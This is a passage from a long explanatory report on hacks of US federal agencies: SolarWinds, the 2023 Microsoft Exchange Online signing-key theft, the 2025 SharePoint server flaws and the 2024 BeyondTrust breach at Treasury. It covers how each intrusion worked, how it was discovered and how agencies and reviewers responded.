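The Justice Department, which gave the most specific figure of any agency, said the hackers had accessed the email accounts of around 3% of its employees but no classified systems, according to PubKGroup's *DOJ, Federal Courts, Other Agencies Targeted by SolarWinds*. The department employs more than 100,000 people, so that is at least 3,000 accounts, far more than the dozens that Microsoft counted at Treasury. PubKGroup's *Federal SolarWinds Investigations Continue* adds that the breach reached 27 US attorneys' offices, which prosecute federal crimes, and exposed large amounts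 of their staff's email. The department has not said publicly which cases those emails concerned.

Justice had also missed a chance to avoid Orion. The server that made its investigators suspicious in 2020 was running only a trial version, according to Zetter's reporting, as quoted by the security company ReversingLabs. The department bought the product in August, while the cause was still unexplained.

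The federal courts reported "an apparent compromise" of their electronic filing system, which holds sealed documents as well as public ones. Hackers could have learned about investigations and witnesses from the sealed documents, but nobody has said publicly whether they read any.

Public lists of victims also include the State Department and the National Institutes of Health, with very little detail. Such lists can mislead. The one compiled by r-dube includes the National Finance Center, part of the Agriculture Department, but the press reports it relied on for that entry attribute that breach to Chinese hackers who exploited Orion by a different method. The list also includes the Pentagon, but GAO's Jennifer Franks told Federal News Network that the Defense Department had not declared a major incident. The department may still have had a minor infection, and GAO had not investigated it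 closely.

### The order to disconnect Orion

CISA issued its emergency directive, *ED 21-01*, on Sunday, December 13, 2020, and gave civilian agencies until noon on Monday to report back. The directive describes disconnecting Orion as the only known remedy. Agencies had to unplug or switch off the suspect versions, block outside traffic to and from the machines that ran them, and remove any accounts the attackers had set up. Each department's chief information officer had to certify that this had happened. CISA also told agencies not to install any patch from SolarWinds until it gave further guidance.

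CISA's order required agencies with trained staff to copy the memory and disks of their Orion servers and look for suspicious accounts and connections before disconnecting the servers. Agencies without such staff could disconnect immediately. Switching off a computer erases its working memory, so some of these agencies probably destroyed traces of what the attackers had done, and those with the fewest experts were likely to learn least about their own breach. CISA had good reason to accept that loss, because a slower shutdown would have given the attackers more time.

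Disconnecting Orion had another cost, because administrators now had to search their networks for intruders without their usual monitoring tool.

Some agencies struggled to find every copy of the SolarWinds software. A former official told Suderman that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had struggled for weeks to work out how many of its servers ran it. If so, any assurance the FAA gave by Monday noon is unlikely to have been based on a complete count. In mid-February the FAA told the Associated Press that the hack had not affected it, and a few days later it said that it was still investigating. GAO's 2020 audit had found that most large civilian agencies had no process for documenting their supply chains.

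The first version of the order required agencies, once they had removed the attackers, to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised and rebuild it. In a large department, that could mean most of the network. On January 6, 2021, CISA replaced this with rules that depended on how far the attackers had got. Every agency that had run an infected version had to carry out a forensic investigation, and if the attackers had gone beyond Sunburst's first contact, it had to consult CISA before rebuilding Orion.

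By then the National Security Agency (NSA) had examined a newer version of Orion and confirmed that it no longer contained the known malicious code. CISA still warned agencies about using this version. The attackers had spent so long in SolarWinds' systems that they probably knew the code well enough to find other flaws.

The directive also covered systems that outside companies ran for agencies. CISA left each agency to list those systems and ask the companies about them. An agency whose own Orion servers were clean could still have a breach to report if a hosting company had run an infected version.

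### How well the agencies worked together

The government ran its response through a Unified Coordination Group, a temporary body for serious cyber incidents. CISA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence made up the group, with support from the NSA. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) examined the performance of this group and of a second one that handled attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers in early 2021.

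Officials told GAO that working with private companies made the response more efficient and that a central forum helped agencies coordinate. Companies played a larger part in the Exchange group than in earlier ones, which suggests the government had learned something from SolarWinds. Officials also complained that sharing information was slow and difficult, which Franks blamed partly on classification. Intelligence agencies, police investigators and private companies hold different clearances, so a warning that one group could read might need rewriting before another could see it.

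Franks agreed with a Federal News Network interviewer that the agencies had worked well together. But in February 2021 the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee had called the response disorganised, and Senator Angus King had complained that nobody was in charge.

GAO's evidence came largely from interviews with the responding agencies and from their own reports on the incident. When the agencies praised the coordination, they were therefore partly judging their own work. The problems they admitted deserve more weight, since officials had little reason to exaggerate them.

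Missing logs were the most damaging of those problems. The House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022) quote GAO's finding that officials reported "significant gaps in agencies' log data". Logs record who signed in, from where and what they opened. When intruders copy an email, the original stays where it was, so a log may be the only sign that anyone has read it. Investigators cannot recover a log that an agency never kept or deleted before December 2020.

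OMB set requirements for logging in 2021. As of May 2026, Commerce, one of the breached departments, still had not given GAO enough evidence that it met them.

### Why so little is public

Agencies may not know what they lost because logs are missing, but they have also published little of what they do know. They had to report major incidents to Congress, but most of those reports are not public. Franks said that GAO, which produced the main public review, had not analysed the agencies' forensic evidence because its task was to assess the quality of the response. Treasury's inspector general investigated a breach, but the public learned of the findings only because a news organisation sued.

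Secrecy has some justification, because Russia would learn from a precise list of stolen emails which thefts the government had noticed, and the list could expose people named in the emails. Secrecy is harder to justify for basic facts, such as how many mailboxes the intruders opened and for how long. The Justice Department published a rough percentage within a month of the discovery.

### The review that never took place

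The government had planned a public investigation. In May 2021 President Biden ordered DHS to set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, loosely modelled on the body that investigates plane crashes, and told it to start with SolarWinds. The board never investigated the breach, and ProPublica has published the fullest history of that decision.

By the time the board began work in early 2022, a serious flaw had become public in Log4j, free software that runs on millions of computers. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas and CISA's director, Jen Easterly, assigned the board that subject instead. The board's chairman, Rob Silvers, a DHS official, said the White House had agreed. He argued that government and industry had already "closely studied" SolarWinds, and that the board should spend its time where it had more to learn.

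GAO at first disagreed. In a draft report on the president's order, it found that the board had not carried out its mandate and recommended that DHS direct it to review SolarWinds. DHS replied that the board's Log4j report and earlier research by CISA had met the order's intent. The department also said that the original 90-day deadline was unachievable and that a new review would duplicate past work.

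GAO then changed its finding to "fully implemented", accepting two documents in place of the missing report. One was the Log4j report, which mentions SolarWinds only once outside its footnotes. The other was a secret 2021 review by the National Security Council, the president's security staff. GAO had not read that review and relied on interviews with people who had contributed to it. It defended its decision by saying the government had taken sufficient steps to review the incident.

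Silvers's argument is reasonable on the technical side, because FireEye, Microsoft and CrowdStrike had explained within weeks how Sunburst and related tools worked, and a board of 15 unpaid volunteers with no power to demand documents might have added little. His argument is much weaker on what the agencies lost and why they failed to notice the intrusion, because the companies' reports were mainly about the attackers. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told ProPublica that security specialists needed a detailed public account of the attack, which a secret report could not give them.

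Wyden feared that the board had another motive for avoiding SolarWinds, namely that a review would have had to document serious negligence by the government. There is no direct evidence of this, but the board did have a conflict of interest. Federal officials held eight of its 15 seats, DHS housed it and supplied its chairman, and the hackers had reportedly read the email of DHS's acting secretary.

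A review might also have examined Microsoft more closely. A former employee told Dudley and Burke that the company had dismissed warnings about the weakness the hackers later used because it feared losing government business. Microsoft did not dispute the account but said it took all security issues seriously. GAO's review did not examine Microsoft's role, and GAO said it had not engaged with the company because it was focused on the effects on the government.

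Wyden thought that proper oversight after SolarWinds might have prevented the theft of officials' email through Microsoft in 2023. DHS disagreed, saying the incidents were quite different and a SolarWinds review would not necessarily have uncovered the later problems. Nobody can now settle who was right. But when the board investigated the 2023 breach, Microsoft promised to carry out all of its recommendations, so a public review could at least put pressure on a vendor.

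## Microsoft, 2023 and 2025: a stolen cloud signing key and a flaw in SharePoint

Federal agencies use Microsoft software for email and document storage, either hosted by Microsoft or run on their own servers. Hackers linked to China have broken into both. In 2023 they used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read hosted email, including the Commerce Secretary's. In 2025 they broke into agencies' own SharePoint servers, which store and share documents, through a flaw that Microsoft had only partly fixed.

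### Whose email the hackers read in 2023

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest public account of the 2023 breach. The board never reviewed the SolarWinds breach, but it interviewed Microsoft, the affected departments and other cloud companies for this review.

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations that used Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. It also got into 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The organisations included the State and Commerce departments, the House of Representatives, three think tanks and four foreign government bodies.

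The hackers chose people who dealt with China. They read the mail of Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary; Nicholas Burns, the ambassador in Beijing; Daniel Kritenbrink, the State Department's senior official for East Asia; and Don Bacon, a congressman on the Armed Services Committee and in the House Taiwan Caucus. Investigators found 13 compromised accounts at State, some belonging to staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's June visit to Beijing. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from State, and the board gives no figure for Commerce.

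The hackers had access to some of the mailboxes for at least six weeks. That is short compared with the SolarWinds campaign, but they were reading the mail before Blinken's visit, when a government preparing to receive him would have wanted it.

Several investigators' work supports the attribution to China. Microsoft had tracked the group for years, and the FBI and CISA judged that the campaign was consistent with a sophisticated state-backed group. Google's researchers linked at least one entity tied to the group to a 2009 break-in at Google and dozens of other companies, and to the 2011 theft of secrets behind RSA's SecurID login codes. If Google's researchers are right, these hackers had been stealing the secrets behind login systems for more than a decade, and Microsoft had good reason to expect them to try to steal its keys.

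### How an old consumer key opened government mailboxes

Microsoft runs separate identity systems for consumers, such as people with Hotmail accounts, and for organisations, each with its own signing keys. A token signed with a consumer key should open only a consumer's mailbox, but two mistakes by Microsoft made it possible for a thief with a stolen consumer key to get into State Department mailboxes.

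The first was to leave an old key in service. Providers normally replace their signing keys from time to time, so that a stolen key soon stops working. Microsoft had automated this for organisations but still replaced consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. After the manual process contributed to a major outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had no alert for ageing keys. The key that Storm-0558 stole dated from 2016. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021 but postponed this, and it still worked two years later.

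The second mistake was in how the email service checked tokens. A service that receives a token checks whether its signature was made with one of the provider's current keys, which the provider publishes in a list. At customers' request, Microsoft supplied a single list covering both identity systems. But it did not adequately update the ready-made code that its own programmers and other companies used to check tokens, so that code did not separate consumer keys from organisations' keys. Exchange Online therefore accepted a token for a government mailbox if it was signed with any key on the combined list.

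With the key and this flaw, the hackers could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox, whereas the SolarWinds intruders had needed a separate key for each victim. Storm-0558 could probably also have used its key on other Microsoft cloud services and some outside companies' applications. After examining its logs, Microsoft was confident that the hackers had accessed only email.

Microsoft thinks Storm-0558 deliberately limited its targets to reduce the chance of detection. The number of victims is therefore a poor measure of how serious the theft was. Most of Microsoft's customers escaped because the group did not target them, much as most Orion customers had escaped in 2020.

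### How the State Department noticed

The State Department's security staff, not Microsoft, discovered the theft. They saw unusual access to their mail systems on June 15, 2023, and the next day an alert they had written, called "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The alert used a log that records each time a person or program opens items in a mailbox, and it compared the programs reading State's mail with those that normally did so.

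The activity could have been innocent, and the alert had given false alarms before. State Department analysts rated it moderate, but they investigated, contacted Microsoft the same day and kept working over a holiday weekend. They had confirmed the break-in by June 19.

Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or taken over someone's device. It did not realise until June 26 that they were making their own tokens. By early July it had revoked the key and corrected the flaw for all its customers. The hackers then tried to get back into the same mailboxes with deceptive emails, which suggests that they had lost their other way in.

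State had the mailbox log because it paid for G5, a more expensive government licence. Few if any of the other victims had bought it. CISA later imitated the hackers' method and concluded that it unavoidably left entries in this log, so organisations without the log lacked the best evidence of the theft.

But the licence alone would not have been enough to reveal the break-in. The log is enormous, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail. State's staff had spent three years learning what normal access to their mailboxes looked like. A small agency with the same licence could easily have missed it.

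Commerce did not have the licence and fared much worse. It learned of the breach from Microsoft on June 23. Microsoft initially dated the theft there to June 21, but later records showed that the hackers had first got in on June 6. Microsoft switched on the better logging for Commerce, but this captured only later activity. Commerce also asked for the records that Microsoft's own security teams had used, partly to check whether the hackers had reached its other bureaus, which include NIST. Microsoft supplied some of them, but the board found that the gaps had prevented Commerce from making a complete assessment.

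British victims did not have the better logs either, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre struggled to verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. The centre also spent two days collecting victims' devices based on Microsoft's first theory, but the devices turned out to have nothing to do with the theft.

Notifying victims was also difficult. Microsoft emailed Bacon, advising him to change his password, but he thought the email might be a fraud, so he changed the password without using the link. About a month later, he learned from the FBI that hackers had been in his account. Other victims ignored Microsoft's warnings as spam, so the FBI decided to contact every account owner it could identify.

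SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft faced intense criticism for charging customers extra for the data they needed to investigate a breach. The charge was hard to justify because the hackers were using Microsoft's key and customers without the log had almost no other way to notice, even though keeping such large logs costs money and a company can reasonably charge for special features. The board recommended that cloud companies provide a minimum standard of logging at no additional charge.

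### What the review board found, and Microsoft's reply

Microsoft could not tell the board how the hackers had obtained the key. It had drawn up 46 possible explanations, including a dishonest employee and a quantum computer powerful enough to break the encryption, and was still investigating nine months after the discovery.

In September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation of how Storm-0558 might have obtained the key. Microsoft wrote that a crash in April 2021 had put the key into a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved so that engineers can find out why the program failed. According to the company, the file had then moved to a part of its network connected to the internet, and Storm-0558 had probably taken it through an engineer's account. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft.

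Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the board in November 2023, but did not correct its public account until March 12, 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft had argued that the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, and it had the better argument. Customers who believed the first account would have thought that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw, when nobody knew whether hackers could still use the same route or had taken other keys.

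Storm-0558 had broken into Microsoft's network before. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a maker of mobile-network technology, and gave one of Affirmed's engineers access to its network from a device that the group apparently already controlled. Between April and August 2021, the group used this access to look for documents about Microsoft's identity systems. Microsoft considers the two intrusions connected, which is plausible, but it has no direct evidence of a link.

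The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the 2023 breach "was preventable and should never have occurred". It identified several measures that would each have stopped the hackers or greatly limited them:

- If Microsoft had kept replacing its consumer keys, or had an alarm for old ones, the 2016 key would no longer have worked.
- If Exchange Online had rejected consumer keys for organisations' mailboxes, the hackers could not have entered State or Commerce this way.
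- If Microsoft had checked for tokens that its own systems could not have produced, it would probably have caught the forgeries itself.

This is the most convincing part of the review, because it does not depend on knowing how the hackers stole the key. The board also found that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate", which is harder to prove from one breach. It cited the decision to stop replacing keys after an outage, the slow correction, and a separate break-in, disclosed by Microsoft in January 2024, in which Russia's SVR got into the company's own email and later its source code. The board also said that other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked, but it based this comparison partly on interviews with Microsoft's competitors, who had an interest in looking better.

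The board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan and timetable for security reforms, and to consider delaying new features until the company had made substantial progress. Microsoft had cooperated fully with the review and had already replaced other signing keys, issued the new ones from a system it considered safer, and improved its monitoring. It also had a wider programme of security work, the Secure Future Initiative. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, credited the company with a significant effort to remove old technology. Joyce was a member of the board and had endorsed its criticism, which makes the praise somewhat more credible, but it came within weeks of the review, too early to judge the results.

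### SharePoint in July 2025: a fix that left the hole open

Microsoft offers SharePoint as a hosted service, SharePoint Online, and as software that customers run on their own servers. The attacks of July 2025 affected only the software on customers' own servers. The attackers combined two flaws, one that let them pose as a legitimate user without logging in and another that let them run code on the server.

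Microsoft issued a security update on July 8, but hackers may have been trying to exploit the flaws by July 7, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025). Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025) reports that the update did not fully solve the problem. CISA described the flaw that attackers were using by mid-July as a variant of one Microsoft had just patched. The hackers had found ways around the first fix, and Microsoft released another on July 21, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Other accounts date the new patches to July 19, when Microsoft publicly acknowledged the attacks.

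An agency that installed the July 8 update immediately therefore remained vulnerable for at least 11 days. Microsoft said that its antivirus software, used with a scanning feature in SharePoint, would still stop attackers who had no login. An agency could also have kept the server off the public internet, but many organisations use SharePoint to share documents with outsiders or with staff working elsewhere.

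Once inside, the attackers uploaded a small script that copied the server's "machine keys". SharePoint uses these to check that certain data from a user's browser is genuine. With a copy of the keys, an attacker can forge that data and may be able to return after the agency has fixed the original flaw. Microsoft therefore told customers to install the new update, replace the keys and restart the web server software. A SharePoint machine key is much less powerful than the signing key Storm-0558 stole, because it works only on the victim's own SharePoint system.

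Microsoft attributed attacks to two Chinese state groups, which it calls Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, and to a third, Storm-2603, which it believed with moderate confidence was based in China. From July 18, Storm-2603 was also using the flaws to install ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. A breached server is not proof of Chinese espionage, both because of the ransomware and because Microsoft was still investigating whether other groups were using the flaws.

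### Which agencies the SharePoint attackers reached

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the best-documented federal victim. Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025) reported that the Energy Department's press secretary, Ben Dietderich, confirmed the breach. The department said the attacks began affecting it on July 18, before the second fix. According to The CyberWire, an anonymous source told Bloomberg that the attackers had also got into other parts of the department.

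The Department of Energy said the attackers had obtained no sensitive or classified information. It called the impact minimal and gave its wide use of Microsoft's cloud as one reason, according to Newser's *Microsoft SharePoint Hack Hit US Agencies*. The department made this statement within days and had an interest in playing down the breach. But its explanation makes sense, because documents already in SharePoint Online were not on the servers the attackers could enter.

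Later reports named an NNSA site, the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes about 80% of the non-nuclear parts for the country's nuclear weapons. Two reports that summarise the same article by the trade publication CSO give different dates. Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws* puts the break-in in August, while ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant* dates the exploitation to July 18.

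The date of the break-in affects who was at fault. On July 18, the plant could not have installed a complete fix, because Microsoft had not released one. A complete fix was available by August, so a break-in then would suggest that the plant was slow to patch or had failed to replace stolen keys. The July date is probably more reliable, because it matches the department's statement about when the attacks began. It is also unclear from the reports whether the intruders were Chinese state hackers or Russian criminals.

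The evidence about the other agencies is weaker. *US DHS Reportedly Breached in SharePoint Hack* (Apostol, 2025) relied on unnamed sources for the claim that the Department of Homeland Security was a victim. Between them, Bloomberg and the Washington Post named the National Institutes of Health and the Education Department, and CPO Magazine lists both. None of these accounts establishes what the attackers took. The Cyber Safety Review Board could not investigate because the Trump administration had disbanded it in January 2025.

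The worldwide count of victims grew as researchers scanned more of the internet. Newser gave an early figure of more than 100 servers at 60 organisations. The Dutch security firm Eye Security later counted more than 400 servers and more than 148 organisations, according to CPO Magazine. Many of these victims may have lost little, even though their servers were compromised.

### Hosted or self-run

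When Microsoft hosts an agency's software, the agency does not have to rush to install fixes, but it depends on Microsoft to protect keys that can open every customer's account.

| | Exchange Online, 2023 | SharePoint servers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the software | Microsoft | The agency |
| How the attackers got in | A stolen Microsoft key and a flaw in how the service checked tokens | Flaws in the product that the first update had not fully fixed |
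| What they could reach | Essentially any mailbox on the service | Vulnerable servers that they could contact over the internet |
| Known victims | 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts | More than 148 organisations |
| What it took to shut them out | Microsoft revoked the key and corrected the service for everyone | Each customer had to install the new update and replace its machine keys |
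| Who had the evidence | Mostly Microsoft, plus customers with the costlier licence | Mostly the customer |

The 2025 flaws did not affect SharePoint Online, the hosted version, so patching speed made no difference to its customers. When Microsoft does find a flaw in a hosted service, it can fix it for everyone, as it did with Exchange Online in 2023, whereas some customers who run the software themselves will always install the fix late.

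An agency that runs its own server has more control over the server and its logs. In 2023, Commerce could do very little about a forged token that Microsoft's service accepted, and it had to ask Microsoft what had happened in Commerce's mailboxes.

Cloud hosting is probably still the safer choice for most agencies, because few have the staff to defend their own servers against state hackers, and new flaws keep appearing. In August 2026, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned in *Active Exploitation of Vulnerabilities in Microsoft SharePoint* (2026) that attackers were exploiting two more flaws in SharePoint Server. The same month, the Swiss government confirmed a breach of its SharePoint servers that affected hundreds of accounts, according to TechRadar's *Swiss government says SharePoint-linked data breach affected hundreds of accounts*.

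The case for hosting is weaker for an agency that a foreign intelligence service particularly wants to spy on. Most Exchange Online customers were safe in 2023 only because Storm-0558 had no interest in them or did not want to risk discovery. It was looking for people like Raimondo and Burns. An agency that moves from a SharePoint server to SharePoint Online also still depends on Microsoft, which then has more of the agency's documents to protect.

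Hosted customers also face risks from other companies' programs that they connect to their accounts, as a campaign in 2026 showed. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes an attack by a group the company calls Storm-0940 involving ConnectWise, whose products IT contractors use to manage their clients' computers. The group used an AI agent system called ARTEX to speed up the work, then misused applications' credentials in Microsoft 365, the hosted suite that includes Exchange Online and SharePoint Online. The SolarWinds intruders had abused the same kind of credentials in 2020. An agency can reduce this risk by limiting which outside programs may read its mail and documents, but it still has to trust the suppliers of the programs it allows.

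## BeyondTrust, 2024: the remote-support key that opened Treasury workstations

In late 2024, intruders got into more than 400 computers at the Treasury Department, including Secretary Janet Yellen's. They used a key stolen from BeyondTrust, a Georgia security company that hosted the software the department's technicians used to repair employees' computers remotely. A company, rather than the department, discovered the intrusion, as in 2020 when the SolarWinds intruders got into Treasury's email. The US government blames hackers backed by the Chinese state, and China denies it.

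### Why the vendor held a key to its customers' computers

Remote-support software lets a technician see an employee's screen, control the keyboard and mouse, and move files to and from the computer, so one help desk can serve many buildings. BeyondTrust's product, Remote Support, was formerly called Bomgar. Its ordinary functions are most of what a spy needs, so an intruder who controls this privileged tool may have no reason to install anything else.

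Some customers run Remote Support on their own servers. Others, including Treasury's Departmental Offices, have used the hosted version, in which each customer gets a separate copy of the service, called an instance. BeyondTrust ran these instances on servers rented from Amazon.

A company that hosts software for many customers has to set up new instances, install updates and let administrators back in when they lose their passwords. Programs usually do much of this work, and they need API keys for it. BeyondTrust called the stolen key an "infrastructure API key", which suggests that it was used for such work.

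The key could reset passwords on customers' instances. That is useful to a vendor, but it also let anyone who stole the key bypass passwords customers had chosen and protected. Treasury could not replace the key because it belonged to BeyondTrust.

### From first suspicion to the letter to Congress

BeyondTrust noticed unusual activity in one customer's instance on December 2, 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. By December 5 it had found that the activity affected several customers and that someone else had the key. It revoked the key and suspended the affected instances that day.

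The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2024) told Congress that BeyondTrust had notified it on December 8. CRN's *BeyondTrust Discloses Compromise Of Remote Support Software* quotes a company statement that seems to date the customer notices to December 5. Both dates can be right if BeyondTrust did not yet know on December 5 that Treasury was a victim. If it did know, Treasury lost three days it could have spent investigating, although the intruders could no longer use the key.

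Treasury called in CISA immediately, and later the FBI, the intelligence agencies and outside investigators. On December 30 Aditi Hardikar, its assistant secretary for management, wrote to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee to report a major incident. Treasury policy classifies every intrusion by an "advanced persistent threat" as a major incident. This is the security industry's term for a skilled and patient group of hackers, usually one that works for a state.

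The letter came 22 days after BeyondTrust's notice. Treasury met the seven-day deadline for telling Congress only if it decided on December 23 or later that the incident was major. Hardikar did not give the date of that decision. Investigators may have needed two weeks to identify the attackers, and under Treasury's policy the attackers' identity made the incident major. The drawback is that Congress may have to wait for an attribution even when the agency already knows that someone has been in its computers.

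### How a password reset opened workstations

According to BeyondTrust's bulletin, quoted in TechTarget's *BeyondTrust SaaS instances breached in cyber attack*, the key allowed "password resets of local application accounts". A local account exists only inside the support software, which checks the password itself without using the customer's central login system. The attackers therefore did not need to find a flaw in any Treasury computer.

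An attacker could therefore use the key to reset the password on one of these accounts and then log in. The service would treat the attacker as a technician and give access to the workstations that the technician was allowed to support. BeyondTrust described the password resets, and Hardikar said the intruders overrode the service's security, entered workstations and opened documents. The login between those steps is an inference, but it is hard to see why else the attackers would have reset the passwords.

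Most defences had little to detect because the support software was already on the workstations, Treasury had approved it, and it was designed to accept connections from outside. Mesazona's *Treasury Hackers Target Sanctions and Intelligence, Report Reveals* (2025), a blog's paraphrase of a Bloomberg article, adds that investigators found no malware on the affected machines. The blog is a weak source, but the detail is consistent with an intrusion through approved software.

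### How the attackers got the key

In December 2024 BeyondTrust had not explained how the key got out, as The Stack pointed out. It gave its answer when it closed its investigation early in 2025. The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) quotes the company's account, which has three steps:

1. The attackers exploited a flaw in another company's application to get into an online system in one of BeyondTrust's Amazon accounts. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning that no fix existed when they used it.
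2. From that system they obtained the infrastructure API key.
3. They used the key on a separate Amazon account, which ran the hosted Remote Support service.

If this is right, BeyondTrust was the victim of a flaw in a supplier's product, and Treasury was two steps removed from that flaw. BeyondTrust had sensibly kept the support service in a separate account, but this did not help once an intruder in the first account could get a key to the second. The company did not name the faulty application, so outsiders cannot easily check its explanation.

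BeyondTrust also found two flaws in its own products during the investigation. The more serious, CVE-2024-12356, scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and let an attacker run commands on the server without logging in. The other, CVE-2024-12686, let someone who already had administrator rights upload malicious files and run commands. BeyondTrust fixed both in mid-December, and hosted customers received the fixes automatically.

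A third flaw became public in February 2025. Researchers at the security firm Rapid7 found it in PostgreSQL, a free database program built into many other products, while studying CVE-2024-12356. A PostgreSQL tool could treat text from an outsider as a command, even after a program had applied the usual safeguards. Rapid7's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025) reports that in every scenario the researchers tested, an attacker had to exploit the PostgreSQL flaw as well to run commands through CVE-2024-12356.

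SecurityWeek then described the PostgreSQL flaw as apparently a critical part of the attacks on BeyondTrust's product, and connected those attacks to Treasury. The evidence for the separate claims is uneven:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The attackers used a stolen BeyondTrust key to get into Treasury workstations | Treasury's letter, consistent with BeyondTrust's findings |
| They got the key through a flaw in another company's application | BeyondTrust's own investigation |
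| Attackers somewhere exploited both of the BeyondTrust flaws | CISA, which added them to its list of flaws in active use |
| An attack through CVE-2024-12356 also needs the PostgreSQL flaw | Rapid7's tests |
| The attackers used any of these three flaws against Treasury | Inference |

The last claim may be true, but the theft of the key is enough to explain the breach. CISA's listing shows that somebody used the BeyondTrust flaws, but it doesn't identify the victims. Rapid7 tested attacks on the support product, whereas the attackers found the key through a different system, so Rapid7's tests don't establish that PostgreSQL was the unnamed application. PostgreSQL does fit in two respects, since it comes from outside BeyondTrust and its flaw was unknown at the time.

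The uncertainty affects what the breach shows about patching. If the attackers needed only the key, Treasury could have installed every available update on its own computers and still lost the same files.

### What the intruders reached

The first public count of compromised computers was too low. On January 2, 2025, an official told Bloomberg that investigators had found roughly 100 (*Computers of senior US Treasury leaders accessed in hack*, Fortune, 2025). Two weeks later, Bloomberg's reporters had seen a Treasury report with a count of more than 400 laptops and desktops. *Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen's Computer in Treasury Breach* (Bleiberg and Tarabay, 2025) gives the fullest account of that report.

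The intruders opened more than 3,000 files. Some concerned investigations by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews such investments for national security risks. Others were "law enforcement sensitive", a label for unclassified material that could harm an investigation if it got out. The intruders also got employees' usernames and passwords.

Two anonymous sources told Bloomberg that the intruders had been in Yellen's computer, and one put the number of files they opened there at fewer than 50. They also entered the computers of Wally Adeyemo, the deputy secretary, and Bradley Smith, the acting under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence. (This is not the Brad Smith who is president of Microsoft.)

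According to the Treasury report, the intruders did not get into the department's email or classified systems. Bloomberg's article describes the files from Yellen's computer as unclassified. Engadget's *China-linked hackers accessed over 400 US Treasury computers, including Janet Yellen's*, which is based on Bloomberg's article, mistakenly calls them classified.

Bloomberg's sources said the files included drafts and notes for policy decisions, travel plans and some internal messages. KMAJ's *Chinese Hackers Targeted Treasury’s Sanctions Office* cites a Washington Post report that the intruders had targeted the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers economic sanctions, along with the Office of Financial Research and Yellen's office. In April 2024, on a visit to Beijing, Yellen had threatened sanctions against Chinese banks that financed trade supporting Russia's war in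 Ukraine. By January 2025, Treasury had not sanctioned any. A draft showing which banks it was considering, or that it was unlikely to act, would have been very useful to the Chinese government.

Officials worried about what the documents could reveal in combination, according to a CNN report cited by SecurityWeek. A travel plan, an organisation chart and a list of meetings may each be harmless, but together they can show who is working on a decision and when it is due.

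Treasury was one of 17 customers whose instances the attackers entered. A source told Bloomberg that the victims included law firms and non-governmental organisations. BeyondTrust also sold products to the Defense, Justice and Veterans Affairs departments, but CISA said in January that it had no evidence of harm to any agency except Treasury.

One trade report, GBHackers' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach*, adds that the attack did not affect BeyondTrust's FedRAMP instances, which meet the government's security standard for cloud services. If so, the Departmental Offices were presumably using an ordinary commercial instance.

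### Targeted offices, unselected files

Bloomberg's two sources in early January thought the intruders had been opportunistic, taking whatever was on the hard drives of the machines they could reach through BeyondTrust, with less stealth than in other campaigns that officials blame on China. Treasury's investigators later reported a more deliberate operation, in which the intruders focused on staff who dealt with sanctions, intelligence and international affairs, gave priority to collecting documents, and worked outside normal hours to avoid detection.

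These descriptions are compatible if the intruders chose whose computers to open but not which files to take. A remote-support tool makes this easy because it gives access to a whole computer at once, and copying whatever is there is quickest.

The focus on sanctions is also weaker evidence of careful targeting than it seems. The compromised service supported the Departmental Offices, Treasury's headquarters, where much of the work on sanctions and international affairs takes place. An intruder opening computers there at random would have found many files on these subjects. Access to such sensitive computers is better evidence of how much damage the key could do than of planning.

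### What later inquiries have added

Hardikar had promised Congress a fuller report within 30 days, and the report that Bloomberg saw in January may have been that one. Treasury staff also briefed members of Congress and their aides in mid-January. The department has not published its findings in the same detail, so most of the figures come from journalists who saw the report or spoke to people who knew about the case.

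No investigation by Treasury's inspector general appears to be public. One may still have taken place, since the inspector general's SolarWinds report also stayed out of public view for years. The Cyber Safety Review Board was disbanded, so it could not examine BeyondTrust as it had examined Microsoft. BeyondTrust's account of its own failure is therefore still the main source on how the key was lost.

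### Yin Kecheng and the attribution to China

In its first letter, Treasury attributed the breach to a Chinese state-sponsored group "based on available indicators", which it did not describe. Its later report named the group as Silk Typhoon, also known as UNC5221. A spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry called the accusation "unwarranted and groundless".

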